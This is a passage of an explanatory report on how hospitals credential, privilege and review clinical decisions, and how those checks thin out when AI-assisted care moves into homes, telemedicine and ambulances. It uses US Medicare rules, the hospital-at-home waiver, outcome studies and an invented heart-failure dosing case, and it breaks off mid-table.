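# Oversight of AI-Assisted Clinical Decisions in Care Outside Hospitals

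## How hospitals check clinical decisions, and what is missing outside them

Clinical oversight means checking the decisions that doctors, nurses and paramedics make about patients. Hospitals do this in four main ways. They verify each clinician's qualifications and set limits on what that clinician may do (credentialing and privileging). They also make it easy to get a second opinion, collect incident reports, and have clinicians examine one another's past cases (peer review). These methods depend on a shared building, a shared record and a single body in charge.

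Much serious care now takes place outside hospitals. Hospitals treat people with heart failure at home, physicians see patients by video, and paramedics make planned visits as well as answering emergencies. Developers are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems for these settings that estimate risk, read heart tracings or propose a treatment. When such a system helps make a decision about a patient at home or in an ambulance, someone still has to check that decision, often without the means of checking available in a hospital.

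### The four checks inside a hospital

Credentialing means verifying a clinician's licence, training and record before that person may treat patients for an organisation. Privileging means deciding which procedures and decisions the clinician may carry out there. A cardiologist, for example, might be allowed to insert pacemakers but not to read brain scans. In the United States, the basic rules are among the conditions a hospital must meet to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Under one of these conditions, the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.22* (2020), the medical staff (the hospital's organised body of physicians and other practitioners) examines each candidate's credentials and makes a recommendation to the governing body, which makes the appointment. Each candidate's file covers licences, training and competence, and the decision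 also draws on peer recommendations, according to *Accreditation 360* (2025), a guide to the standards of the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits US hospitals.

NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a summary from the association of people who run credentialing offices, says that under federal rules a practitioner with privileges must provide or order all patient care in a hospital and must stay within the scope of those privileges. Privileges also need renewing, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, recommends in *A-0340* (2008), an item in its manual for hospital inspectors, that the medical staff reappraise each practitioner at least every 24 months. The governing body makes these rules enforceable because it is legally responsible for the hospital's conduct under the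 Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.12* (2021), and its refusal of a privilege applies on every ward.

A second opinion is another qualified clinician's judgement on a decision, given before the decision takes effect. It is the least formal of the four checks. Some second opinions start with a written request to a specialist, but in many a nurse simply asks a doctor in the corridor whether a dose is right. US rules support second opinions mostly by keeping staff close together. The ordinary Medicare conditions require nursing on the premises around the clock and a registered nurse immediately available. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) also requires that staff have the chance to discuss a patient when one hands the patient over to another. Both clinicians can look at the same patient and open the same record. If they disagree, the next step is escalation,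 which means passing the patient to a more senior clinician or a higher level of care.

An incident report records an event that harmed a patient or could have done so, so that others can learn from it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.21* (2020) requires hospitals to track errors and harmful events, analyse their causes, act to prevent them and share the lessons throughout the hospital. This duty extends to services provided by contractors. It also covers near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but did not. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) explains that near misses are included because they expose weaknesses that could hurt someone later. CMS lets each hospital choose its own reporting system, but inspectors ask whether the system can sort errors by shift and by the unit where they occurred. Sorting by unit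 is hard to apply to care in a patient's home.

Even with all the advantages of a hospital, this check works badly. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether they had recorded harm events that its own reviewers had found among Medicare patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that they had missed about half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives detailed figures for 266 events in patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of them and had definitely recorded 94, or 35%. For the other 16%, the inspectors could not tell. Of the 48 recorded events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those led to any change. Staff had often not thought of the missed events as harm. In a companion memo, *Hospitals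 Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 events they were required to report to outside authorities.

An older HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that these systems captured 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later study also counted events that hospitals caught through other kinds of surveillance. In the older study, nurses filed most of the reports, usually about things they noticed during ordinary care. In the later sample, hospitals caught events mainly through reviews of medical records (54%) and real-time patient monitoring (40%). So incident reporting needs staff near the patient or a complete record, and preferably both.

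In peer review, others in a clinician's profession examine that clinician's past cases to judge and improve the quality of care. *A-0347*, another item in the CMS manual, lists it among the ways the medical staff oversees everyone who practises in the hospital. Joint Commission standards divide the work into ongoing evaluation, which gathers performance data on every clinician with privileges, and focused evaluation, which looks more closely at one clinician, for instance when a concern comes up. Review can lead to retraining or reduced privileges, and the clinician has a right to a hearing and an appeal. Hospitals find ongoing evaluation hard to keep up. In Joint Commission (2026) slides on the 2025 inspections, three of the most frequently cited medical staff failings concerned having a process for it, collecting the data, and using them.

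Reviewers need the whole record and enough colleagues in the same field to judge a case fairly. They also need some legal protection, because a doctor who loses privileges may sue. The federal Health Care Quality Improvement Act gives US reviewers some protection, but symplr, which sells credentialing software, notes in *Federal Regulations & Other Standards For Credentialing and Privileging* that antitrust claims continue.

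In a hospital, one check can also lead to another. An incident report can prompt a focused review, which can lead to restrictions on a clinician's privileges, because the same institution holds the report, the case notes and the power to grant or withdraw privileges. Outside a hospital, these may be split among three organisations.

### Care outside the building

Hospital at home is inpatient-level treatment in the patient's home, under a hospital's responsibility. American hospitals offer it to Medicare patients under a federal waiver that Congress has extended to September 2030, according to CMS's *Acute Hospital Care at Home Data Release Fact Sheet* (2026). TechTarget reported that 419 facilities in 39 states had approval by 22 September 2025. The waiver suspends, among other requirements, the rules that nursing be provided on the premises at all hours and that a registered nurse be immediately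 available, which keep another clinician near the patient. AHA's *CMS announces acute hospital care at home program* (2020) described the replacement at the scheme's launch. A registered nurse evaluates the patient once a day, in person or remotely, and nurses or paramedics visit twice a day. The patient may therefore be alone or with family for most of the day.

In telemedicine, the clinician and patient are in different places. US rules call the clinician's location the distant site and the patient's the originating site, and let a hospital rely on credentialing that the distant organisation has already done. Remote monitoring means sending measurements such as pulse, weight or oxygen level from the patient's home to a clinical team. It can be part of hospital at home, or continue for months for someone with a chronic illness who never sees the team in person.

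Ambulance crews work under a medical director, the physician who authorises and answers for the service's clinical work but is rarely at the scene. For a live opinion, American crews call an emergency physician by radio or telephone. For *Enhancing prehospital decision-making*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 ambulance clinicians from four agencies in one urban area of the north-eastern United States. One paramedic described waits of up to 20 minutes, because a single physician may be covering many areas. Another described parts of the city with no signal, and a third thought the biggest issue was that physicians "can't see the patient and it's all verbal". The crews have no scanner or laboratory, and one interviewee called part of the job "educated guesswork". Twenty volunteers from one city are a small sample, and the study did not measure how common the long waits are.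 However, distance and poor signal are unlikely to be milder problems for rural services.

Community paramedicine sends paramedics into homes for planned or urgent care, often to avoid a trip to hospital. Their decisions on these visits can be harder to check than those made on an emergency call. A patient who stays at home may not see another clinician until the next visit, whereas one who goes to hospital will see one within the hour.

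Systems for learning from mistakes are also less developed in home care than in hospitals. *Quality and Safety Management of Advanced Medical Technologies in Homecare*, a Dutch study of nurses who use advanced equipment in patients' homes, found that they were well aware of safety and used to settling problems within their own team. When a team settles a problem itself, other teams don't hear about it. The study concluded that employers still have to develop incident reporting systems in which these nurses feel safe and supported. *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument* reports that its researchers knew of no questionnaire made specifically to measure safety culture in home care.

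Oversight depends less on the type of service than on who is responsible for the care. In hospital at home, the patient is legally an inpatient, so the hospital's governing body and medical staff still have authority over the care and its reporting system still applies, but they have difficulty seeing what happens. An ambulance agency or telehealth company is responsible for its own clinicians, and its managers and medical director can check credentials and review cases. However, it often doesn't learn what happens to the patient after the call or ride ends, because the hospital that later finds out whether the decision was right is a separate organisation with separate records. An AI service that a patient uses directly is even further from hospital oversight, since there may be no clinician involved whose privileges could be limited or who could consult a colleague.

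### What the AI systems do

These settings use several kinds of AI. Risk scores use measurements to estimate how likely a patient is to get worse, and many trigger an alert above a set threshold. Other software checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a heart attack or a dangerous rhythm. Dispatch software helps handle emergency calls, for example by flagging a probable cardiac arrest or choosing which ambulance to send. Conversational systems take a patient's history in ordinary language, and some also propose a diagnosis or treatment.

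Any of these systems can advise a clinician or decide alone, though the line between the two isn't always clear. Software that decides alone has long been used outside hospitals. A public defibrillator analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and lets a bystander give a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. No clinician reviews that decision before it takes effect, and waiting for one would kill people. Other software may only suggest a dose for a physician to accept or reject. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking (automation bias), and a physician who approves every suggestion adds little oversight. Software that issues alerts both advises and decides. It advises a clinician when it sounds an alert, but when it stays silent no clinician looks, so it has in effect decided alone that nobody needs to.

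*Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of existing work. It is a scoping review, which maps research without grading its quality. The researchers searched six databases for work published between 2013 and 2024 on AI in out-of-hospital emergency care. They included 236 publications from 41 countries and sorted them by the stage of care at which the AI would act.

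| Stage | Publications | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 46 | Forecasting demand, siting ambulance stations |
| Dispatch | 32 | Sorting calls by urgency, assigning ambulances |
| Response | 43 | Routes, traffic signals, drones carrying defibrillators |
| On scene | 75 | Heart rhythms, ECGs, whether and where to transport |
| Prognosis | 19 | Predicting survival or hospital admission |
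| Analysis of past data | 21 | Trends and disparities in care |

The whole-system and response rows make up 89 of the 236, and most of these are logistics that a credentials committee would have no reason to review. The clinical decisions are mainly in the on-scene row, with some in dispatch and prognosis. Reported accuracy for these decisions looks good. For recognising rhythms in cardiac arrest, Miles and colleagues cite scores above 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Predicting who will need admission to hospital was less accurate, at about 0.77.

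Fewer than 15% of the publications (at most 35) described a working deployment with real patients, and fewer than 5% described sustained use with evaluation. The abstract describes gains of 10–20% in coverage from system-level tools as "demonstrated", but according to the discussion they came from simulations. Few studies tested a tool on patients as they arrived, although one randomised trial tested software for recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls. In the American interviews, crews told Bai and colleagues that they had apps for calculating doses and looking up protocols, but nothing that would suggest what might be wrong with the patient. Crews may not use a tool even when it is installed. In an earlier study that the same researchers cite, crews had a program to help decide whether older people who had fallen needed hospital, but used it with only 12% of eligible patients.

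The 15% is a share of papers, though, so it is a poor guide to how many ambulances carry AI today. A company can sell a product for years without publishing on it, and the review included only work in English. It also left out hospital at home and the monitoring of chronic illness. Its largest gap is recent work. The search stopped at 2024, and only 11 of the 236 publications relied mainly on language processing, so the review barely covers the conversational systems that now take histories and propose treatment. It is good evidence that, up to 2024, researchers built far more than services adopted, but it provides almost no evidence about these newer systems.

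### A patient with heart failure at home

An invented case can show where the checks would fall. A 78-year-old woman with heart failure is on her third day of hospital at home. Her heart pumps weakly, so fluid collects in her legs and lungs, and she takes a diuretic, which makes her kidneys pass more water. She may struggle to breathe if the dose is too low, while too high a dose lowers her blood pressure, harms her kidneys and may make her faint. Each morning an AI system reads her weight, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. Today her weight is up by 1.5 kilograms, and the system proposes doubling the dose. A paramedic is with her for the morning visit, and a hospital physician joins by video.

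Suppose that the number is misleading, because she stepped on the scale in her coat and shoes.

On a ward, privileging would have settled who could change the dose, and in the home it still partly does. The physician holds privileges at the hospital, and under the Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2026) staff give drugs on the orders of the licensed practitioner responsible for the patient, so the system's proposal has no force until the physician orders it. The paramedic's position is less clear. He may work for an ambulance agency, and either the agency's medical director or the hospital must have established that he can give this drug in a home. Nobody has credentialed the software, because the federal rule on medical staff provides for physicians and other practitioners. The rule does not require a hospital committee to check how well the software performs in 78-year-olds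 with failing kidneys, though a committee could have done so.

On a ward, the second opinion would probably have come from a nurse who had weighed the patient herself, or from a pharmacist reviewing the day's orders. At home it has to come from the paramedic, the only person who can press a thumb into her shin to feel for fluid, measure her blood pressure as she stands up, and notice the coat. The software's output is not a second opinion in the sense used here, because it is not a qualified clinician's judgement. It may even weaken the paramedic's opinion, because a physician who reads "double the dose" before looking at the patient already has an answer in mind, and a paramedic who disagrees has to contradict both the program and the doctor.

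If the paramedic speaks up, the patient gets her usual dose and the event is a near miss. A nurse on a ward might have reported it, although the inspector general's figures suggest that such reports can't be relied on. In her living room, there is even less to prompt a report. The paramedic corrects the weight and drives to the next visit, and the system keeps using scale readings from other people's homes without extra checks. If he says nothing, she takes the double dose and falls that night. Her daughter finds her and calls an ambulance. The ambulance agency records the crew's account of the fall, and the hospital records the dose. The company that made the software may have the record of its reasoning, if anyone kept it. The hospital will know that she came back because it has to count such transfers for CMS, but the count doesn't link her fall to the coat.

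Peer review would come weeks later. The hospital's medical staff can examine the physician's decision, and the agency's medical director can examine the paramedic's, but each would see only half of a conversation that lasted perhaps four minutes. Neither can review the software as a peer. A fault that affects hundreds of patients can also look like bad luck in a single case, and only someone who can combine all the cases would see the pattern. The hospital and the vendor are the natural candidates to do this, because the hospital has the outcomes and the vendor may be the only one with data from other hospitals.

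If a telehealth company had been in charge that morning, the physician might never have worked with the paramedic, or there might have been no paramedic to see the coat. Or the patient might have had no care team, only a box of tablets in the cupboard and a chatbot on her phone that she told about her weight. If she doubled the dose on the chatbot's advice and fell, the first clinician to hear about the advice might be the emergency doctor who treated her, and only if she thought to mention it.

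## Hospital care at home under the hospital's own rules

In the invented case, a hospital was still responsible for the care of the woman with heart failure. The federal programme that would cover her, Acute Hospital Care at Home, extends the hospital's duties to the patient's home. CMS launched it in November 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic had filled hospital beds. *Lessons from CMS' Acute Hospital Care at Home Initiative* (Adams, Wolfe and colleagues, 2024) reports that 366 hospitals had taken part and more than 31,000 patients had received care by October 2024.

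### What Medicare waives and what it keeps

The U.S. Code's *Extension of Acute Hospital Care at Home initiative* exempts participating hospitals from Medicare conditions concerning nurses on the premises and the physical building. The building conditions include the Life Safety Code, a set of fire-protection standards that few homes could meet. The law also lets the home count as the originating site for telemedicine and lets contractors deliver inpatient services there on the hospital's behalf.

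The nursing waiver lifts only the requirement that a nurse be in the same building as the patient. According to CMS's *Report on the Study of the Acute Hospital Care at Home Initiative* (2024), a hospital must still make nursing available to every home patient 24 hours a day, in person or remotely.

The other conditions, including those on privileges and error tracking, stay in force, and the statute adds some duties. Care at home must meet the same standard as inpatient care, whether the hospital or a contractor provides it. Patients must come from a ward or the emergency department, and a physician must document that each one needs inpatient care. CMS can remove a hospital that stops meeting these criteria.

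### The safeguards that replace the ward

Hospitals commit to the programme's best-known standards, two visits a day and a 30-minute emergency response, when they apply through CMS's *Acute Hospital Care at Home*, a request form that a senior executive must sign. The statute doesn't include these numbers and leaves safety standards to the health secretary. The details below come from the 2024 version of the form and may change, because CMS proposed separate paperwork for the programme in April 2026 (Rural Health Information Hub, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

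A physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) must first examine the patient in person. After that, one of them must examine the patient every day, remotely if the patient's condition allows. A registered nurse also evaluates the patient each day, writes the nursing plan, and may decide that paramedics can make both daily home visits. Because the nurse can work remotely too, the patient may see only paramedics in person after the first examination.

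The hospital must also send two sets of vital signs a day to a credentialed member of its team. This is the closest the form comes to a check on software, because an AI system may read the same numbers but can't be the only one to do so. CMS leaves any monitoring between those two sets to the hospital's own policies.

If the patient gets worse, they must be able to reach the team by voice at once, and the team must be able to connect a nurse or physician immediately. Emergency staff must be able to reach the home within 30 minutes. The hospital may rely on the 911 system for this, in which case the responders probably work for an ambulance agency and answer to its medical director, leaving the hospital with the least control when the patient is in the most danger. The 30 minutes also start only when someone notices a problem. CMS requires a plan for patients who stop responding to remote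 contact, but a patient who is quietly getting worse between visits depends on a monitor or a relative to raise the alarm.

Each hospital must set up a safety committee for the programme, similar to the meetings where hospital doctors review deaths and complications. The committee reviews the numbers of unanticipated deaths, escalations from home to hospital, and patients treated before the hospital sends them to CMS. Hospitals report weekly or monthly, depending on their experience. CMS counts any death between admission and discharge as unanticipated, including one after a transfer back to the hospital building, unless the patient was receiving hospice or palliative care.

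These figures are a weak basis for oversight. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, points out that nobody checks them against claims or enrolment data. In 2022, hospitals reported 22 unanticipated deaths (0.36% of patients) and escalated 7.2% of patients, according to MedPAC's *Medicare's Acute Hospital Care at Home program* (2024). Only 105 of the 284 reporting hospitals had discharged anyone from the programme, and 51 of those had 25 cases or fewer. At the national rates, a hospital with 25 patients a year would expect about two escalations a year and one unanticipated death every 11 years, so its committee would learn very little from the totals and would have to read the cases.

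### The 2025 lapse and the new law

The waiver depends on a law with an end date, and Congress has let it lapse twice. The House Ways and Means Committee warned in its report on the *Hospital Inpatient Services Modernization Act* (2025) that the authority would expire after 30 September 2025 unless Congress acted. It did expire, and the amendment history in the U.S. Code dates the law that revived the programme to 12 November, six weeks later. That law extended the waiver only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for a few days during a partial government shutdown, according to TechTarget's *Telehealth, hospital-at-home waivers get years-long extensions*. The current extension followed in early February and runs to 30 September 2030.

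Each extension changed only the end date, so the statute now reads as though the authority had never lapsed. In October 2025, hospitals couldn't count on a later extension to cover the lapse. Without the waiver, the on-premises nursing rule applied again, and no hospital could meet it for a patient at home.

The 2026 law requires a second study, due by 30 September 2029, and gives CMS $2.5 million for it. CMS must compare home and hospital patients on outcomes, costs and staffing, including the use of contracted staff and the ratio of nurses. It must look at how much families do, and at whether patients who come straight from the emergency department fare differently from those who come from a ward. It must also analyse the timing, frequency and causes of transfers from home to hospital, which may be the most useful part of the study for oversight. If the cause is recorded, CMS could distinguish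 a patient whose infection got worse from one who fell after a wrong dose.

In August 2026, CMS (2026) listed a new tool for collecting data on the quantity, intensity and mix of services in the programme.

### How patients fare

Congress had already required one study, which CMS published in September 2024. It covered November 2020 to July 2024 and compared home patients with ordinary inpatients at 332 participating hospitals in 38 states. CMS found that home patients generally had lower mortality within 30 days. They also had lower rates of all six hospital-acquired conditions it examined, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

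Neither group had consistently fewer readmissions within 30 days. The difference was significant for half of the conditions compared. Adams and colleagues list the conditions with each group's average risk score, which Medicare calculates from a person's age and illnesses to predict the cost of care. A higher score generally means a sicker patient.

| Condition | Readmitted, home | Readmitted, hospital | Risk score, home | Risk score, hospital |
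|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory infection, major complications | 16% | 13% | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Sepsis, major complications | 14% | 12% | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Simple pneumonia, some complications | 11% | 15% | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease, some complications | 14% | 20% | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| Simple pneumonia, no complications | 6% | 13% | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The risk scores differed significantly for only two of these conditions, respiratory infection and pneumonia with some complications. In both, the sicker group had more readmissions, as one would expect wherever the patients were treated. The largest relative gap, 6% against 13% for uncomplicated pneumonia, is harder to explain from the scores, but they leave out much, such as whether the patient lives alone.

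Physicians send home the patients they expect to do well there, and each hospital writes its own criteria. *Patient Characteristics and Clinical Outcomes of Acute Pyelonephritis* describes those of the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, where a patient must be clinically stable, have a safe home and pass a social screening. Anyone who needs intensive care or more than five litres of oxygen a minute stays in hospital. These rules are sensible, but they make home and hospital patients hard to compare because the two groups differ from the start. CMS also found that home patients were more likely to be white and to live in cities, and less likely to be on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

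Statistical matching doesn't remove the bias that arises when physicians choose which patients to treat at home. *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay* (Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,174 home patients with 11,697 similar inpatients, all on Medicare, aged 65 or over and admitted in 2021 or 2022. During the stay, 0.4% of the home patients died, against 3.6% of the inpatients, although a model based on insurance claims predicted similar mortality for the two groups, 3.0% and 3.3%. Home care alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, the physicians who chose the patients could see things that the claims don't record, such as how ill someone looked on arrival. Vakkalanka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Readmission rates, 11.7% for home patients and 11.0% for inpatients, did not differ significantly.

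A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who goes home. Maniaci, Sangaralingham and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in a hybrid hospital-at-home program versus traditional inpatient care*, randomised 1,150 acutely ill patients at three hospitals between July and October 2023. In the home group, physicians saw patients only by remote link while a care team visited in person. Death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, the main outcome, occurred in 17.3% of the home group and 19.8% of the hospital group, which met the trial's criterion for home care being no worse. More home patients than hospital patients said they were very or extremely comfortable (84.4% against 60.9%).

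The result for deaths alone is less clear. Within 30 days, 25 home patients (4.4%) and 19 hospital patients (3.3%) had died, though none of the home patients died while receiving hospital care at home. The difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 27% lower at home to about two and a half times as high. Readmissions were much more common than deaths, so they account for most of the combined result. Still, the trial is the best evidence available that carefully chosen patients do about as well at home, at least in a programme with the Mayo Clinic's resources. It doesn't support the huge survival advantage in the matched comparison.

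An earlier and much smaller trial, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, provides more evidence about oversight. MedPAC reports that only 2% of its 43 home patients had a specialist consultation, compared with 31% of the 48 who stayed in hospital. Home patients had a median of 3 laboratory orders, compared with 15. Hospitals that MedPAC interviewed also described fewer consultations and tests at home. Fewer consultations mean fewer chances for someone else to notice a mistake, although some of the extra tests on a ward are surely unnecessary and the home patients in Boston did not do worse.

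None of these comparisons tests the oversight of AI. Maniaci and colleagues randomised patients to a place of care and did not compare care with and without AI, so their trial doesn't show that a hospital's dosing software is safe. The national studies can't make that comparison either, because Medicare's administrative data don't show which patients had remote monitoring or other digital tools.

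### Where the hospital's control thins

Most of the practical weaknesses come from the number of outside organisations involved. Mayo's own programme used one command centre and a supply chain run through vendors to care for patients in two states, according to *Implementation of a virtual and in-person hybrid hospital-at-home model*.

The clearest account of these weaknesses is a 2026 alert from AMC PSO, a Patient Safety Organization run by the Risk Management Foundation of the Harvard Medical Institutions. Patient Safety Organizations are federally listed and collect confidential safety reports from care providers. A task force of physicians, nurses, pharmacists and managers from hospital-at-home programmes met four times between December 2024 and May 2025 and agreed on three areas of risk: vendors, patient selection and medicines. The alert gives the consensus of people who run such programmes,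 but no figures on how often each problem causes harm.

The task force worried that vendors might have gaps in training, uneven quality and too little supervision of staff, and might not be equipped to work around the clock. It recommended a separate escalation procedure for each vendor and a failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff list in advance the ways each step could go wrong. It also advised programmes to keep the hospital's usual systems where they can, including the one for safety reports, which would have given the paramedic who noticed the coat somewhere to report it.

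According to the advice on choosing patients, a high escalation rate may mean that a programme is taking people who are too ill. If no patient ever has to return to hospital, the team may be turning away people who would have done well at home. A safety committee that aims for zero escalations would miss this second problem.

More people handle medicines in hospital care at home than on a ward. A courier may carry them, heat may spoil them on the way, and patients sometimes take them without a nurse in the room. The task force suggested barcode scanning in the home, tamper-evident packaging, temperature indicators, and pill boxes in two colours to separate the doses that patients take themselves from those a clinician gives. It also wanted staff to assess whether each patient can manage their own medicines. These measures catch a wrong tablet but not a wrong order, because a doubled diuretic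 dose that a physician has approved will scan correctly.

### When the vendor also supplies the AI

Suppose one company provides the scale, the tablet, the visiting paramedic and the software that proposes the dose. A paramedic who thinks the software is wrong has to object to their own employer's product. If the hospital wants to know how often the proposed doses have been wrong, it has to ask the company that sells the software. The company might also update the software between visits without anyone at the hospital noticing.

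The hospital can't pass on its responsibility, and the statute's rule on equal standards of care plainly covers a contractor's nurses and paramedics. Whether a software licence counts as a service under that rule is less clear. A hospital could deal with much of this by writing a contract that requires a log of every proposal and what the clinician did with it, notice before the software changes, and a way for the vendor's staff to report concerns directly to the hospital. It could also include the software in its failure analysis and ask what happens when a weight is wrong or the connection drops. These steps follow from the task force's advice on vendors, but nobody has shown how well they work for AI.

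Software may also help choose the patients. The AMC PSO task force suggested using electronic health records to identify suitable people automatically. If the program picks someone too ill for home care, the mistake may show up as an escalation, but if it misses someone who would have done well at home, that person stays on the ward and nobody files a report. A program trained on past choices could also favour white patients in cities, as those choices did. The physician must still document that each selected patient needs inpatient care, but nobody has to sign anything for patients the program never suggested.

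The statute, CMS's 2024 form and the AMC PSO alert don't mention AI. CMS asks hospitals to describe the devices that keep patients in touch with the team, so a hospital could disclose its software there, but it isn't required to say which decisions the software influences or who reviews them. CMS could ask for this without waiting for Congress, because the U.S. Code lets the health secretary set further safety standards and run the programme through instructions to hospitals.

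### England's virtual wards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has similar services called virtual wards, though some offer little more than monitoring and are less intensive than the American programme. NHS hospitals and community services run them under their ordinary registration with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, rather than under a waiver that can lapse. A senior clinician is expected to lead each virtual ward.

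The more important difference is that a national standard, DCB0160, requires NHS organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of the ways the software could harm patients. The standard applies equally to AI systems on virtual wards and inside the hospital. A physician won't learn from the log that a particular patient was weighed in her coat, but the organisation has to consider the risk of a false reading before the first patient goes home.

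## Credentialing distant clinicians and approving AI systems

The physician who joins a home visit by video may work for another hospital, or for a telemedicine company several states away. The patient's hospital still has to grant that physician privileges, even though its medical staff may never have met them. Since 2011, a federal rule has let the hospital rely on checks made by the physician's own organisation. Similarly, a hospital that uses outside software has to trust something that other people built and tested.

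### How one hospital relies on another's checks

Medicare used to make hospitals credential every telemedicine clinician as if they worked on site. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs* (2011), the notice that changed this, explains that small hospitals struggled to comply. A large academic centre might offer a rural hospital hundreds of specialists, and the rural hospital had to process an application from each one, often with nobody on staff who knew the specialty well enough to judge them. Many hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission accepted one another's decisions instead, a practice known as privileging by proxy. This didn't meet Medicare's rules, and in July 2010 the Joint Commission lost the special legal status under which it had allowed the practice. CMS then made privileging by proxy legal from July 2011, with conditions.

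*Condition of participation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, starts by requiring a written agreement between the two organisations. When the distant site is a Medicare hospital, the agreement makes that hospital's governing body responsible for appointing and overseeing the clinicians it supplies. CMS has no direct authority over a telemedicine company, so the agreement must bind the company to credentialing standards at least as strict as a hospital's. Inspectors can ask the patient's hospital for this agreement, but they cannot inspect the company.

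Each clinician must hold privileges at the distant site, which sends the patient's hospital a current list of those privileges. CMS also expects the hospital to have access to a clinician's complete file on request. The clinician needs a licence issued or recognised by the state where the hospital is. States also generally require a licence where the patient is, so a physician treating a hospital-at-home patient who lives across a state line may need to meet both states' requirements.

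The patient's hospital must also have evidence that it internally reviews the clinician's performance there, and it must send the results to the distant site for use in that site's periodic appraisals. The results must include at least every adverse event that results from the clinician's telemedicine services and every complaint the hospital has received. The eCFR's *Condition of participation* sets nearly identical terms for critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals with their own Medicare rules. At these hospitals, a single responsible person may make the decision instead of a governing body.

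A hospital can delegate the credentialing decision to the distant site because both would review the same diplomas, references and training records. The patient's hospital still has to review the clinician's performance itself, because the distant site can't see what happens after the video call.

Hospitals' reports to the distant site are probably the weakest part of the arrangement. CMS estimated that each hospital would send about 32 a year and spend an hour on each. A hospital can report only the harm it notices, and the inspector general's findings suggest that it would miss much of the harm that occurs. Near misses may not be reported at all, because the rule now in force covers only events that result from the service, though CMS described its original proposal as also covering those that "could have resulted" from it. If the paramedic noticed the coat in time, the hospital would not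 have to tell the physician's employer.

Some commenters on the proposal opposed privileging by proxy altogether. One warned that governing bodies would use it to bypass their own medical staff and to threaten local doctors with replacement. CMS answered that hospitals had used the practice for years and that it knew of no evidence of such problems. However, CMS acknowledged in the same notice that most Joint Commission hospitals had not faced routine federal checks of their privileging, so it was not well placed to find any.

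When an attending physician asks a colleague for informal advice, by telephone or any other means, the rule requires only the attending physician to have privileges. But a specialist who provides a formal consultation needs them too, even if the specialist only reads a scan hours later.

### Credentialing without a hospital

The 2011 rule covers only people who are patients of a hospital. CMS gives the example of someone who uses the video equipment at a rural hospital to see a distant doctor, as they might in an ordinary office visit. If the hospital hasn't taken that person on as its patient, the rule doesn't apply. Medicare's conditions for rural health clinics and federally qualified health centres don't require credentialing and privileging, although the federal grant programme for health centres does.

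A telemedicine company that treats people directly usually decides for itself which clinicians to take on. Each clinician needs a state licence, and the company can check the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Insurers often check the clinicians in their networks, but a patient who pays in cash doesn't benefit from that. Accreditation can add an outside check, but it is voluntary. According to comments that CMS summarised in 2011, the Joint Commission accredited nearly 2,000 of about 30,500 outpatient organisations, a group that also included dental offices and surgery centres. The company doesn't have a hospital's separate medical staff and governing body, so the managers who need more doctors on the rota may also approve them.

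Ambulance services have a more definite procedure. The *National EMS Scope of Practice Model* (2019), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's guide for states, sets out four separate requirements. A paramedic must complete an education programme, pass a certification examination, obtain a state licence, and then get the local medical director's permission to practise. The guide calls this last step credentialing, although it also serves much of the purpose of privileging in a hospital.

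In a typical service, a new paramedic passes a test on the local protocols, demonstrates skills such as managing an airway, and works under a field training officer. The medical director then decides whether the paramedic may work without the training officer. The director can hold back particular procedures, require retraining or later withdraw permission. A paramedic who joins a second agency generally has to satisfy that agency's medical director as well.

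The medical director has a further decision to make for community paramedicine, because changing a long-term medicine in someone's home is different from emergency treatment. For the woman with heart failure, the director would have to be satisfied that the paramedic could assess fluid overload and give a diuretic at home, within the limits of state law. In England, the Health and Care Professions Council, a national regulator, registers each paramedic and the employer defines the role, so a paramedic's authority depends less on one physician's permission.

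### Putting software through the same steps

The procedure for a distant clinician can be adapted for an AI system, with some gaps.

| Check on a distant clinician | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreement | Contract with the developer | A home-care vendor may hold the contract instead of the hospital |
| Current list of privileges | List of approved tasks, patients and software version | A conversational system may answer questions outside the list |
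| Recognised state licence | Federal clearance as a medical device, for some products | Some decision-support software needs no clearance |
| Internal performance review | Testing and monitoring on local patients | A small programme sees few errors |
| Return of adverse events and complaints | Reports to the developer | Other hospitals with the same fault may not hear of it |

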